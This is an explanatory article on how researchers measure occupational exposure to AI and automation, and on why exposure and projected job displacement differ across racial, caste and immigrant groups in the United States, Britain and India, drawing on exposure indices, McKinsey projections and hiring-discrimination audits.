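# Unequal exposure of minority groups to AI automation and its political effects

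## What exposure to AI means and how it is calculated for a group

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes some kinds of work far more than others. For example, a program that drafts letters and fills in forms can change much of an office clerk's job but little of a roofer's. Ethnic, racial and caste groups tend to hold different jobs, so AI can affect one group sooner or more strongly than another. Some groups may lose work while others become more productive. This can also have political effects, since people who lose work may vote differently and may come to distrust the authorities that regulate AI. A minority group here means an ethnic, racial, caste, Indigenous or immigrant group of any size that has less power than its country's majority or dominant group.

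Much of the evidence relies on exposure scores. Researchers assign a score to each occupation, then average the scores over a group's workers. Studies disagree on whether minorities are more or less exposed than majorities, partly because researchers construct the scores differently.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, use the example of producing a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the fibres, weaving the cloth, dyeing it, advertising it and shipping it. In their model, a firm gives each task to whatever does it most cheaply, which may be a machine or one of several types of worker. Automation happens when machines or algorithms become productive enough to take over tasks from people. A technology can therefore remove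 part of a job and leave the rest, and the workers who specialised in the lost part lose the most.

A worker's exposure to AI is the share of her tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Suppose an accounts clerk spends equal time on five tasks: typing invoices into a ledger, answering suppliers' emails, matching payments to orders, settling disputes by phone, and sorting out problems with colleagues face to face. If AI could do or greatly speed up the first three, her exposure is three-fifths, or 0.6. She has this exposure even before adoption, the actual use of AI, which begins only when her employer buys the software or she starts using a chatbot. Adoption is automation if the software enters the invoices without her, and augmentation if it drafts replies that she corrects and sends, because she keeps the task.

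Displacement is the loss of hours or jobs that follows from automation. A count of layoffs would miss some of it because, as Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, a worker who loses tasks may move to other work in the same firm, or the firm may hire fewer new workers.

Two clerks with the same score of 0.6 can also fare differently, for reasons given in *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). If AI takes over the easy part of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people qualify for it, and pay may rise. If AI makes the difficult part easy, more people can compete for the job and pay may fall. Employment can also grow if AI makes output cheaper and customers buy enough more of it.

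### How researchers build the scores

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at OpenAI. It covers 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations, taken from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the work done in each American occupation. People rated whether a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT that reads and writes text) could cut the time each task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks separately. A task counts as directly exposed if the model alone could save that much time, partly exposed if the model would need extra software to do so, and otherwise unexposed. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

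An occupation's exposure score depends heavily on how much weight it gives to tasks that need extra software. Eloundou and colleagues calculated three versions of the score, giving these tasks no weight, half weight or full weight, and the average occupation scored 0.14, 0.30 or 0.46 on the human ratings. The half-weight version became the standard. On that version, about 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

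Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much that convention matters. Using the GPT-4 ratings from 2023, they counted the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 and found 5.5 million with no credit for the extra software, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Evidence about AI cannot settle which figure is right, because the weight is a judgement about how much unbuilt software should count today.

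Exposure scores also depend on who or what rates the tasks. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. Northwestern University's summary of this research, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, reports that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 placed them much lower. Human raters can also lack context. The people who labelled work activities for Eloundou and colleagues mostly did not know which occupation each activity belonged to, so "execute sales or other financial transactions" covered both a casino cashier and an online merchant.

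Felten, Raj and Seamans scored abilities instead of tasks, a method they describe in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023). They list ten uses of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 human abilities, such as inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers rated how closely each use relates to each ability. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings, and an occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent and how important each ability is in that job. To measure exposure to chatbots alone, they set the weight on every use except language modelling to zero. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones (1 would be a perfect match), although telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top of the list.

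These ability scores do not run from 0 to 1, so researchers often convert different scores into standard deviations, a unit based on how far values typically lie from their average. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) converts the Eloundou and Felten scores this way but warns that sharing a unit does not mean they measure the same technology.

Both rest on American job descriptions, whereas the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, built its index on the international classification of occupations, which many countries use. For the original 2023 version, ILO researchers asked ChatGPT to rate each task and justify the rating. They counted every task in an occupation equally because, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, the classification has no data on which tasks matter most. The 2025 revision added Polish labour data, a survey of workers and expert review. It sorts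 occupations into four levels of exposure, according to a summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*. About a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the top level.

Recent exposure scores agree fairly well with each other. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a high correlation between the ILO's 2025 scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues. Older scores can differ sharply, as Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found when they compared several with wages. The 2017 score by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who asked experts which whole occupations machines could take over, has a correlation of –0.56 with pay, so it tends to rate low-paid work as more exposed. The Felten and Eloundou scores have correlations of +0.54 and +0.42, so they tend to rate better-paid work as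 more exposed. A study of minority workers that uses the 2017 score may therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that uses the Felten or Eloundou score, even if both agree on who does which job. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) argues that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely restate how much thinking, as opposed to physical work, a job involves.

### What no score predicts

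Exposure scores do not forecast job losses. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict whether or when firms would adopt the technology, and did not separate uses that help workers from uses that replace them. Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it leaves open whether AI helps or replaces workers.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out several limits of all such measures. The scores leave out wages, prices and the cost of installing AI, so they cannot show when a machine would be cheaper than a person. They also don't measure how likely firms are to adopt AI, which depends on law and custom as well as cost. They describe work as it is done today, but firms often reorganise work around a new technology, which can eliminate tasks without automating them. Finally, researchers have no agreed interpretation of a high score, which might mean that the occupation will disappear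 or that its workers will need some retraining.

Several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on potential exposure to AI but low on current use, according to a review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Exposure scores built from chatbot logs are closer to actual use, but they reflect who uses the chatbot.

Exposure scores also become outdated. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies still rely on ratings from 2023, which were based on that year's technology. Over the next three years, the best models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and other skills, rose by about 26%. The O\*NET task list has also had twelve quarterly updates since 2023, which added, dropped or re-rated tasks.

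### From occupations to groups

To calculate the exposure of a group, researchers combine the occupation scores with a survey or census that records who does which job. They multiply the share of the group in each occupation by that occupation's score and add up the results:

$$E_g = \sum_o s_{g,o} \times e_o$$

Here $s_{g,o}$ is the share of group $g$'s workers in occupation $o$, and $e_o$ is the occupation's exposure. Multiplying each term by $d_o$, the fraction of that exposure that leads to displacement, gives the share of its work that the group loses.

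The following example is invented. Its economy has three kinds of job and two groups of workers.

| Job | Exposure | Part of the exposure that displaces | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 0.5 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Clerical | 0.6 | 70% | 15% | 25% |
| Manual | 0.1 | 80% | 35% | 45% |

Group A's exposure is 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.375. Group B's is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.345. Group A is more exposed by 3 percentage points.

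Group B loses more work than group A, although it is less exposed. Professional jobs lose 0.5 × 20%, or 0.10 of their work, while clerical jobs lose 0.42 and manual jobs 0.08. Weighted by job shares, group A loses 0.141 of its work and group B 0.171. Group B loses more because a quarter of its members hold clerical jobs, where AI mostly replaces people, while half of group A holds professional jobs, where AI mostly assists them. Exposure scores don't include the shares of exposed work that AI replaces (20%, 70% and 80% here), so anyone estimating a group's losses from its exposure has to get those figures from another source or assume them.

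Disagreements between scores can change a comparison of groups when they affect some occupations more than others. In the example, a stricter rater who took 0.05 off every occupation's score would lower both groups' averages by 0.05 and leave the gap at 3 points. If the rater cut only the professional score, from 0.5 to 0.35, the gap would disappear, and a deeper cut would make group B the more exposed. So the 3.6-fold spread that Yin and colleagues found in average exposure matters less for group comparisons than the dispute over accountants, which changes the order of the occupations.

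A gap in exposure can look stable or much wider depending on whether it is stated as a difference or a ratio. When Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the index with newer models and adjusted it to records of how people use Claude, average exposure fell from 0.177 to 0.086 among the lowest-paid fifth of American workers and from 0.498 to 0.418 among the highest-paid fifth. The difference between the two groups barely changed, from 0.32 to 0.33, but the ratio rose from 2.8 to 4.9.

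### What the averages hide

The formula gives everyone in an occupation the same score, although two people with the same job title may do different tasks. Suppose that group A's clerks in the invented economy mostly deal with clients and group B's mostly enter data, so that their true exposures are 0.5 and 0.7 instead of 0.6 for both. Group A's average becomes 0.360 and group B's 0.370, which makes group B the more exposed group. Researchers cannot detect this with standard occupation data. Broad categories make the problem worse because each one averages over many detailed occupations. In the scores that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses, the major occupational groups range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

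The employment data behind the estimates of Eloundou and colleagues mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy, which leaves out many self-employed, informal and undocumented workers. If a minority group has many such workers, its average exposure describes only some of its members. The job descriptions used to measure exposure may also not fit work outside the United States. For example, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that an IT developer's work in India may differ substantially from the same job in America.

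Countries also classify minority groups differently. American surveys record race and Hispanic origin, while Indian surveys record caste categories such as Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. The French census does not collect data on race or ethnicity, so researchers there often rely on where people or their parents were born. The same label can cover different populations. In Britain "Asian" usually refers to people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi descent, while in the United States it also includes large Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese communities. The exposure gap for Asian workers in one country therefore cannot be used to predict the gap in the other.

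## Which groups are more exposed

In the United States, White and especially Asian workers are more exposed than Black and Hispanic workers to AI that reads and writes. Black, Hispanic and Native American men face more risk than White men from robots and older software. These findings look contradictory, but the researchers behind them scored different machines. In November 2026 the consultancy McKinsey published a projection that covers both kinds. In it, AI and robots take over a similar share of every group's work but replace Black and Latino workers somewhat more often than White and Asian workers. (American sources use "Hispanic" and "Latino" for largely the same people.)

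### AI that reads and writes

Eight months after ChatGPT appeared, the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, published an early comparison of AI exposure by race, *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (Kochhar 2023). It started from 41 broad activities that O\*NET lists for all occupations, such as getting information or handling and moving objects. Pew's researchers used their own judgement to rate 16 of these as highly exposed to AI, 16 as moderately exposed and nine as barely exposed. They then ranked occupations by how important the highly exposed activities are compared with the others, and called the top quarter "most exposed". Mechanical drafters, who draw detailed diagrams of machinery, are in that quarter. Their highly exposed activities have an average importance of 3.28 on a five-point scale, and their barely exposed ones 2.36.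 For nannies the figures are 2.36 and 3.03.

In 2022, 24% of Asian workers held one of the jobs most exposed to AI, compared with 20% of White, 15% of Black and 13% of Hispanic workers. The gap by schooling was wider. 27% of workers with a bachelor's degree held such a job, compared with 12% of those who stopped at high school and 3% of those who did not finish it. The most exposed workers earned $33 an hour on average, and the least exposed $20. Kochhar left robots out of the analysis, but noted that low-wage workers, people without a high school diploma and younger men are more exposed to them.

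Pew's ratings were informed guesses about what AI might do. Two years later, *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025), published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, used records of what people actually ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study took the share of Claude conversations that concerned each task, gave more weight to tasks that workers perform often, and added up the results by occupation. Some of Pew's ratings did not match these records. For example, Pew's researchers had rated operating vehicles and machines as highly exposed, but no Claude conversations matched that activity. As in Pew's study, White and especially Asian workers were more exposed than Black and Hispanic workers. The gap between Asian workers and the average was much wider than in Pew's study, but the two studies drew their racial categories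 differently, which may account for part of the change.

This measure is the share of all Claude conversations that fall on an occupation, not the share of the occupation's tasks that AI could do. A broad occupation therefore has a larger share than a narrow one. University and college teachers account for 20% of conversations, partly because the census combines 37 teaching occupations into one.

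Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns also separated automating uses, where someone hands Claude a whole task, from augmenting uses, where the person and Claude work on it together. Controlling for job content and worker characteristics, they estimated that a 1% rise in automating exposure is associated with 2.3% lower hourly wages, and a 1% rise in augmenting exposure with 2.5% higher wages. Because these nearly cancel out, a 1% rise in total exposure is associated with wages only 0.5% higher. Average pay is $55 an hour in the ten occupations where augmenting uses most exceed automating ones, and $33 in the ten where automating uses lead.

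These are correlations, and Claude probably did not cause the pay differences. The wage data cover 2024, and Anthropic released the conversation records in early 2025. More likely, people in well-paid jobs tend to use Claude as a collaborator, while the tasks of lower-paid office jobs are easier to hand over entirely.

If that is right, the higher exposure of White and Asian workers might mostly mean that AI helps them with their work. But White and Asian Americans were also more exposed to language-based AI on a measure Anthropic published in March 2026, which gives extra weight to uses at work and to automated uses, where AI replaces a person's effort. According to the news site TechInformed, workers in the most exposed quarter were 11 percentage points more likely to be White than workers with no exposure, and almost twice as likely to be Asian. They also earned 47% more.

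*The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) found the same kind of gap between castes in India, where graduates from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes score 0.24 to 0.37 standard deviations below upper-caste graduates in the same district.

### A small and uncertain gap in Britain

British evidence is much less clear. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rate how far AI could help with 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. They combined the ratings with a 2023–24 survey in which 5,784 workers described how important each activity was in their own job, so two people with the same job title can get different scores. The models' estimates of the share of British jobs that are highly exposed ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. But the models ranked the jobs in largely the same order, so the researchers gave each worker a position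 from 0 to 100 in that order.

White and ethnic minority workers differed by 3.7 points on this scale, a gap that narrowly misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.056) and is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. In their discussion of the gap, Henseke and colleagues do not say which group ranks higher, so the estimate cannot show whether Britain resembles the United States. The gap is also small compared with the 25.3 points by which graduates ranked above workers whose highest qualification was at secondary level.

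A single "ethnic minority" category could hide larger, offsetting gaps if some minority groups rank above White workers and others below. However, the ethnic gap was no longer distinguishable from zero when people in the same detailed occupation were compared. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that give everyone in an occupation the same score, although the 44 activities cover only about a third of British working hours.

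### Robots and older software

Henseke and colleagues' ranking of jobs has a correlation of –0.58 with Frey and Osborne's 2017 scores and –0.47 with a measure of exposure to robots. Its correlation with other measures of exposure to generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, is between 0.75 and 0.80. The jobs that chatbots can help with most thus tend to be the ones that older measures rated as safe, so the ranking of groups by exposure can also reverse.

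American studies that use the older approach fit this pattern. Ian McManus of Emerson College examined two measures of the risk that automation displaces workers, covering more than 1.4 million Americans in 385 occupations. His publisher's summary, *What are the effects of workforce automation across race and gender* (2023), reports that, with other characteristics held equal, Black men faced 5.8% more risk than White men, Hispanic men 3.9% more, Native American men 2.8% more and Asian men 0.9% less. Holding other characteristics equal tends to make such gaps smaller than they are in practice. If Black men leave school earlier on average, and less schooling leads to riskier jobs, that part of their risk is attributed to education rather than race.

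*On the Frontlines*, from the UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute, covers only California. It matched Frey and Osborne's scores to census data for 2018 to 2022 and studied the 20 largest occupations with a score of at least 0.70. About 4.5 million Californians worked in those occupations.

| Group in California | Share of all workers | Share of workers in the 20 high-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|
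| Latino | 38% | 52% |
| White | 36% | 26% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 16% | 13% |

Latinos were the only group overrepresented in the high-risk jobs. Black and Native American workers held these jobs in proportion to their numbers. McManus's national finding for Black men therefore does not appear in this sample, which combines men and women and covers only 20 occupations.

The list of occupations explains most of the Latino figure. Latinos made up 93% of one category of farm workers, 82% of landscaping workers and 76% of construction labourers. Construction scores near the bottom for exposure to language-based AI, so a Latino construction labourer in Los Angeles can count as high-risk in one study and almost unexposed in another.

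The UCLA researchers acknowledge that the 2017 scores are old, and many farms and building sites still rely on manual labour. Neither study measured jobs that machines had already eliminated.

### McKinsey's projection for 2035

McKinsey's projection covers both software and robots in one model. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026), the consultancy's Institute for Economic Mobility broke about 900 occupations into work activities, combined them with government data on who does which job, and projected how demand for labour would change between 2025 and 2035.

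Under this model, automation takes over about the same share of hours in every racial group. Physical work helps explain why a gap in exposure to chatbots need not become a gap in total automation. It accounts for 35% of Black workers' hours and 39% of Latino workers' hours, but only 26% of White workers' hours. Most of those hours count as safe in chatbot-based scores, but McKinsey's modellers expect robots to do some of them.

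The groups differ in the share of their automated hours that would be displaced rather than augmented. McKinsey counts an automated hour as displaced if employers then need less labour, and as augmented if the saved time goes into higher output or new activities, even when the machine does the original task alone. According to Gioino's *Fortune* article *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* (2026), 40% of the automated hours of Black workers and 41% of those of Latino workers would be displaced, against 37% for White and 36% for Asian workers. McKinsey's modellers assume that machines replace people mostly in standardised, easily checked tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as answering a routine billing question, rather than in tasks like adjusting a patient's medication. Black and Latino workers spend more of their hours on the first kind of task. Duwain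 Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Gioino that displacement does not differ much between physical and mental work, so the amount of physical work does not by itself explain the higher displaced share.

The work each group loses is the share of its hours that machines take over multiplied by the displaced share. Gioino and EconoTimes both report that automation could reduce American work hours by 21% by 2035. That could mean that machines take over 21% of hours, or that employers no longer need people for 21% of hours. The second reading fits the other figures better. Estrada (2026) reports in *McKinsey*, another *Fortune* article, that AI could automate more than half of American work hours over the decade. If machines took over 55% of hours and displaced 38% of those, the loss would be 21%.

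The table works out both readings, using a round 50% for the second.

| Group | Share of automated hours displaced | Hours lost if machines take over 21% | Hours lost if machines take over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 41% | 8.6% | 20.5% |
| Black | 40% | 8.4% | 20.0% |
| White | 37% | 7.8% | 18.5% |
| Asian | 36% | 7.6% | 18.0% |

On the first reading, Black workers lose 0.6 percentage points more of their hours than White workers, and Latino workers lose 0.8 points more. On the second, the gaps are 1.5 and 2 points. In relative terms, Black workers lose 8% more hours than White workers on both readings, and Latino workers lose 11% more.

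Gioino's main figure is larger, with Black and Latino workers about 20% more likely than White workers to need an entirely new occupation by 2035. If that likelihood rose in proportion to hours lost, displacement would account for only about half of the difference.

Unequal exposure probably comes from which occupations shrink. Workers can stay in an occupation even if machines take over some of their hours, provided demand for its services grows enough. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud et al., 2026), a McKinsey study, estimates that nationally, automation could remove labour demand worth about 36 million jobs while growth adds more than 40 million. Only about 11 million workers, or 7% of employees, would have to change occupation. Most of them work in office support, retail and transport. Low-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as high-wage workers to be among them, according to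 an earlier article, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026).

Black workers are overrepresented in each of the six occupations where McKinsey projects the steepest falls in demand. They hold 37% of jobs sorting and processing mail, about three times their share of the workforce, and McKinsey projects that demand for that work will fall by more than half. Latino workers hold 43% of jobs packing goods by hand. If workers stayed in their current types of job, total hours would grow by 5.8% for Asian workers and 3.4% for White workers by 2035, but by only 2.1% for Black workers and 1.4% for Latino workers.

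The 20% difference is modest in absolute terms. If 7% of all employees need a new occupation, and workers who are neither Black nor Latino need one at the same rate as White workers, then about 7.9% of Black and Latino workers would need one, compared with 6.6% of White workers, a gap of 1.3 percentage points.

These projections come from a model by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on using AI, and Ramírez and colleagues describe their results as "not measurements of observed change". Their estimate of 11 million workers ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate and how much labour they shed as a result. The racial differences in displacement are only a few points wide, so a different judgement about a few common activities could change them. EconoTimes notes that the cost of equipment and infrastructure may slow the spread of robots compared with software.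 If it does, machines would take over fewer of Black and Latino workers' hours of physical work by 2035, and these workers' losses would be smaller than McKinsey projects.

### Differences inside each group

Racial averages combine men and women, who often do different work. Kochhar found that 21% of women held one of the most exposed jobs, compared with 17% of men. The clearest example is office and administrative support, where women hold most of the jobs and where Estrada reports that about 80% of the hours could be automated by 2035.

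Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that women were more exposed than men in every racial group except Asian workers, among whom men were more exposed. They suggest that this is partly because Asian men are more likely than Asian women to have higher education, while nationally women are more likely to have it. For Black and Native American workers, the difference between men and women was not statistically significant. The pattern may not hold in other countries, as women and men ranked almost equally in the British survey.

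McManus finds the opposite pattern for older kinds of automation. Compared with White men, Black men face 5.8% more risk, Black women 1.1% less, and White women 1.6% less. The gap between Black and White women is only about half a point, so the disadvantage of Black workers in his study falls almost entirely on men. Asian men face slightly less risk than White men, while Asian women face 0.8% more.

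Estimates of how exposed Black men in transport and warehousing are to automation depend heavily on the measure. No Claude conversations match the operation of vehicles and machines, so van and forklift drivers have almost no exposure on a score built from chatbot use. Ramírez and colleagues, who include robots and other machines, place transport and logistics among the fields with the most shrinking employment.

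Latino workers in California's high-risk jobs also differ from other people in the same jobs. In the UCLA study, most of the Latinos were men (58%), while most of the non-Latinos were women (54%). Among the Latino men, 38% were not citizens, compared with 30% of all employed Latino men. Latina women in these jobs earned $15 an hour on average, $4 less than other women in the same occupations. Latinos made up 68% of workers in the high-risk jobs in the Central San Joaquin Valley and Kern County, both farming areas, but a quarter or less in some northern parts of the state.

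Immigrants as a whole are similarly divided. Kochhar found an especially large pay gap between the most and least exposed foreign-born workers, as did Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns. An average for immigrants therefore combines well-paid workers whose jobs AI can do or assist and low-paid workers whose jobs it barely affects.

### Which statement holds under which measure

| Measure | Machines covered | Result |
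|---|---|---|
| Pew's ratings of activities (Kochhar) | AI, without robots | Asian workers most exposed, then White, Black and Hispanic |
| Claude conversations (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns) | One chatbot | Asian and White workers more exposed than Black and Hispanic |
| Risk of displacement (McManus) | Robots, AI and other automation | Black, Hispanic and Native American men above White men; Asian men below |
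| Frey and Osborne's scores in California (UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute) | Computer-controlled equipment | Latinos above their share; Black workers level; White and Asian workers below |
| Hours automated by 2035 (McKinsey) | AI and robots | About equal |
| Automated hours displaced by 2035 (McKinsey) | AI and robots | Latino and Black workers above White and Asian |
| Ratings by nine language models in Britain (Henseke and colleagues) | Generative AI | A gap of 3.7 points at the edge of significance, direction not stated |

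None of the American results supports a general claim about minorities. Asian Americans, for example, are the most exposed to language-based AI but have the smallest share of displaced hours in McKinsey's projection. Claims about Black and Latino workers also need to specify whether the technology includes robots and whether the figure measures work that AI could do or work that people would lose.

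## Why groups hold different jobs

Everyone in an occupation gets the same exposure score, so a gap in average exposure between two groups comes entirely from occupational sorting, the uneven spread of groups across occupations. Sorting has several causes, which often affect the same person. Someone from a poor district may have attended a weak school, know nobody who works in an office and have a name that recruiters discriminate against. Researchers try to separate the causes because each calls for a different remedy.

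### The causes of sorting

Schooling has a large effect on who holds exposed jobs. Henseke and colleagues found that British graduates rank 37 points higher in exposure than workers who did not reach secondary-level qualifications, a difference ten times the gap between White and ethnic minority workers. A group with fewer graduates would hold fewer exposed jobs even if every employer hired fairly. But groups with the same level of schooling can still hold different jobs. *Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) reports that 14% of employed White American men with a bachelor's degree were engineers in 1960, compared with 3% of Black men with one. In 2018 White graduates were still twice as likely to be engineers. Some of that difference may come from what people studied and where, which a count of degrees leaves out.

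The clearest evidence on hiring comes from résumé audits. Researchers send employers fictitious applications and assign the names at random, so any difference in replies must come from how employers treat the names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

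Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, studied which jobs show the most discrimination. In 2016 and 2017 they sent four résumés to each of 9,220 job advertisements for new graduates. For management jobs, the callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for White men, a 43% reduction. For office and administrative support, the gap was only 1.7 points. Braun and colleagues think the gap is larger for management because recruiters have more discretion there. Recruiters judge a future manager on vague qualities such as leadership but can check a clerk's skills more objectively. An internship in sales or a programming skill closed the minority callback gap in jobs with little discretion but did not narrow it in jobs with much discretion.

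If AI mostly assists managers and mostly replaces clerks, this kind of discrimination steers Black graduates towards jobs that AI is more likely to replace. But the audit covers only employers' first replies to new graduates. It cannot test for discrimination in promotion because the applicants were fictitious.

Where people live limits which jobs they can reach. Among Indian graduates, the gap in AI exposure between castes shrinks by a little under half when researchers compare people of the same age and sex in the same district. The part of the gap that disappears may still reflect past exclusion, which may have determined where families settled.

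Social networks add to the effect of place. People often hear about vacancies from relatives, friends or former classmates, so members of a group that already holds many software jobs can share news of openings and advice. Hiring audits don't measure this advantage because their fictitious applicants don't know anyone at the company.

Immigrants face further obstacles, including language and foreign qualifications that employers do not recognise. *Immigrant–native pay gap driven by lack of access to high-paying jobs* (Hermansen, Penner and colleagues, 2025) uses records from nine European and North American countries to compare immigrants with natives who do the same job for the same employer. Immigrants earned 17.9% less overall but only 4.6% less within the same job, according to *Immigrants earn about 18 percent less on average* (2025), a press release from IAB, a German research institute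 that took part in the study. About three-quarters of the gap therefore arises because immigrants work in lower-paid jobs. For immigrants' children, the overall gap was 5.7%.

This result does not rule out bias as a cause of the gap, because an employer who refuses to hire immigrants for good jobs creates segregation. Business Today's *Immigrants in wealthy countries earn less* (2025) wrongly presented the result as evidence that segregation, and not bias, causes the gap. Hermansen and colleagues themselves recommend measures against bias in hiring and promotion.

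Finally, past exclusion can shape today's jobs even if today's employers treat everyone alike. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of criminal records. If the police discriminate, Black applicants will have more records than equally qualified White applicants, and an employer who applies the same rule about records to everyone will still reject more of them. The study included an audit over several rounds of hiring to measure such indirect effects. Employers discriminated more when applicants had no experience. The applicants they discriminated against then had fewer chances to gain the experience that later employers valued highly, so a small early disadvantage grew.

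Exclusion has also concentrated some groups in certain kinds of office work. Clerical jobs have long offered Black American women without degrees a route to a stable income, according to *From Plantations to Platforms* (Akanegbu, 2026), a literature review for the research organisation Data & Society. The review also cites federal reports that Black and Hispanic workers are underrepresented in the high-tech sector and more often hold technology jobs in other industries, where pay is lower.

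### Task-based discrimination in the United States

Hurst and colleagues studied why Black men caught up with White men in some occupations but not in others. In 1960, 12% of White male graduates and 2% of Black male graduates worked in sales. By 2018, about 10% of each group did, but the gap in engineering remained.

They scored more than 300 occupations on four kinds of task. Abstract tasks involve solving problems or managing people, routine tasks follow set standards, and manual tasks need coordination of eye, hand and foot. Contact tasks, a category they created for this study, involve dealing with colleagues and customers. They then used census data on native-born men aged 25 to 54 to compare how much of each kind of task Black and White men did.

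In 1960, Black men's jobs required 0.25 standard deviations less abstract work and 0.21 less contact work than those of White men with the same schooling. By 2018, the contact gap had almost disappeared, while the abstract gap had barely changed. Hurst and colleagues built a model to explain why the two gaps changed so differently.

In the model, each man chooses the occupation that is worth most to him. Leaving out personal tastes and everything that does not depend on tasks, occupation $o$ is worth this much to a Black man $i$:

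$$u_{io} = \sum_k \beta_k \, \tau_{ok} \, (\phi_{ik} + \eta_k + \delta_k + \gamma_k)$$

Here $\beta_k$ is what the labour market pays for task $k$, $\tau_{ok}$ is how much of that task the occupation requires, and $\phi_{ik}$ is the man's skill at it. The other three terms are barriers, which are zero for White men and usually negative for Black men:

- $\eta_k$ is a gap in average skills, which Hurst and colleagues attribute to past and present discrimination in schooling and training.
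- $\delta_k$ is lower pay for the same skill.
- $\gamma_k$ covers barriers that do not affect pay, such as employers who won't hire Black men for the task or customers who treat them badly.

The racial gap in who does a task reflects all three barriers, but the gap in pay for the task reflects only $\eta_k$ and $\delta_k$, because $\gamma_k$ affects which job a man takes and not what the job pays him. The pay gap must be corrected because, when barriers are high, only unusually skilled Black men enter an occupation, and their skill hides part of the pay penalty. Hurst and colleagues then used tests that teenagers took before they started work to separate the effect of skills from that of pay discrimination.

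For contact work, almost the whole barrier was $\gamma_k$. Black men in these jobs earned about the same return on contact tasks as White men, and the surveys found essentially no racial gap in social skills. That leaves exclusion or mistreatment, which would be most common where prejudiced people have to deal with Black workers face to face. Consistent with this, the contact gap in 1980 was larger in American states where White residents expressed more prejudice in surveys. Differences in prejudice account for 44% of the variation between states in the contact gap, compared with 6% for the abstract gap.

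About half of the barrier to abstract work came from differences in skills, and most of the rest came from lower pay for the same skills. This split is less certain because test scores may not measure the skills of Black and White teenagers equally accurately.

The audits cast some doubt on customers' prejudice as the main reason for the contact gap. Braun and colleagues found that contact widened callback gaps only in jobs that also required analysis or managing people. If customers were the whole problem, Black applicants should do about as badly when applying for routine jobs with a lot of contact, such as bank teller, as for jobs such as sales manager. WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* reports that in the audit by Kline and colleagues, companies with many customers favoured White-sounding names even for jobs without customer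 contact. That points to company habits or hiring practices as well as to customers.

### Why progress on pay stopped after 1980

In 1960, Black men earned about 33% (40 log points) less than White men with the same schooling. By 1980 the gap was about 18% (20 log points). Hurst and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to weaker racial barriers. About half came from changes that helped Black men in every kind of job, such as civil rights law and a higher minimum wage, and half from lower barriers to particular tasks. The relative pay of different tasks changed little over those two decades, so it had little effect on the gap.

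After 1980, abstract work became much better paid. Its price in the model ($\beta_k$) rose from 0.75 to 1.02 by 2018, while the prices of contact and routine work barely moved. Black men gained less from this because fewer of them did abstract work, and because Black men in abstract work earned less for it than equally skilled White men or had lower measured skills.

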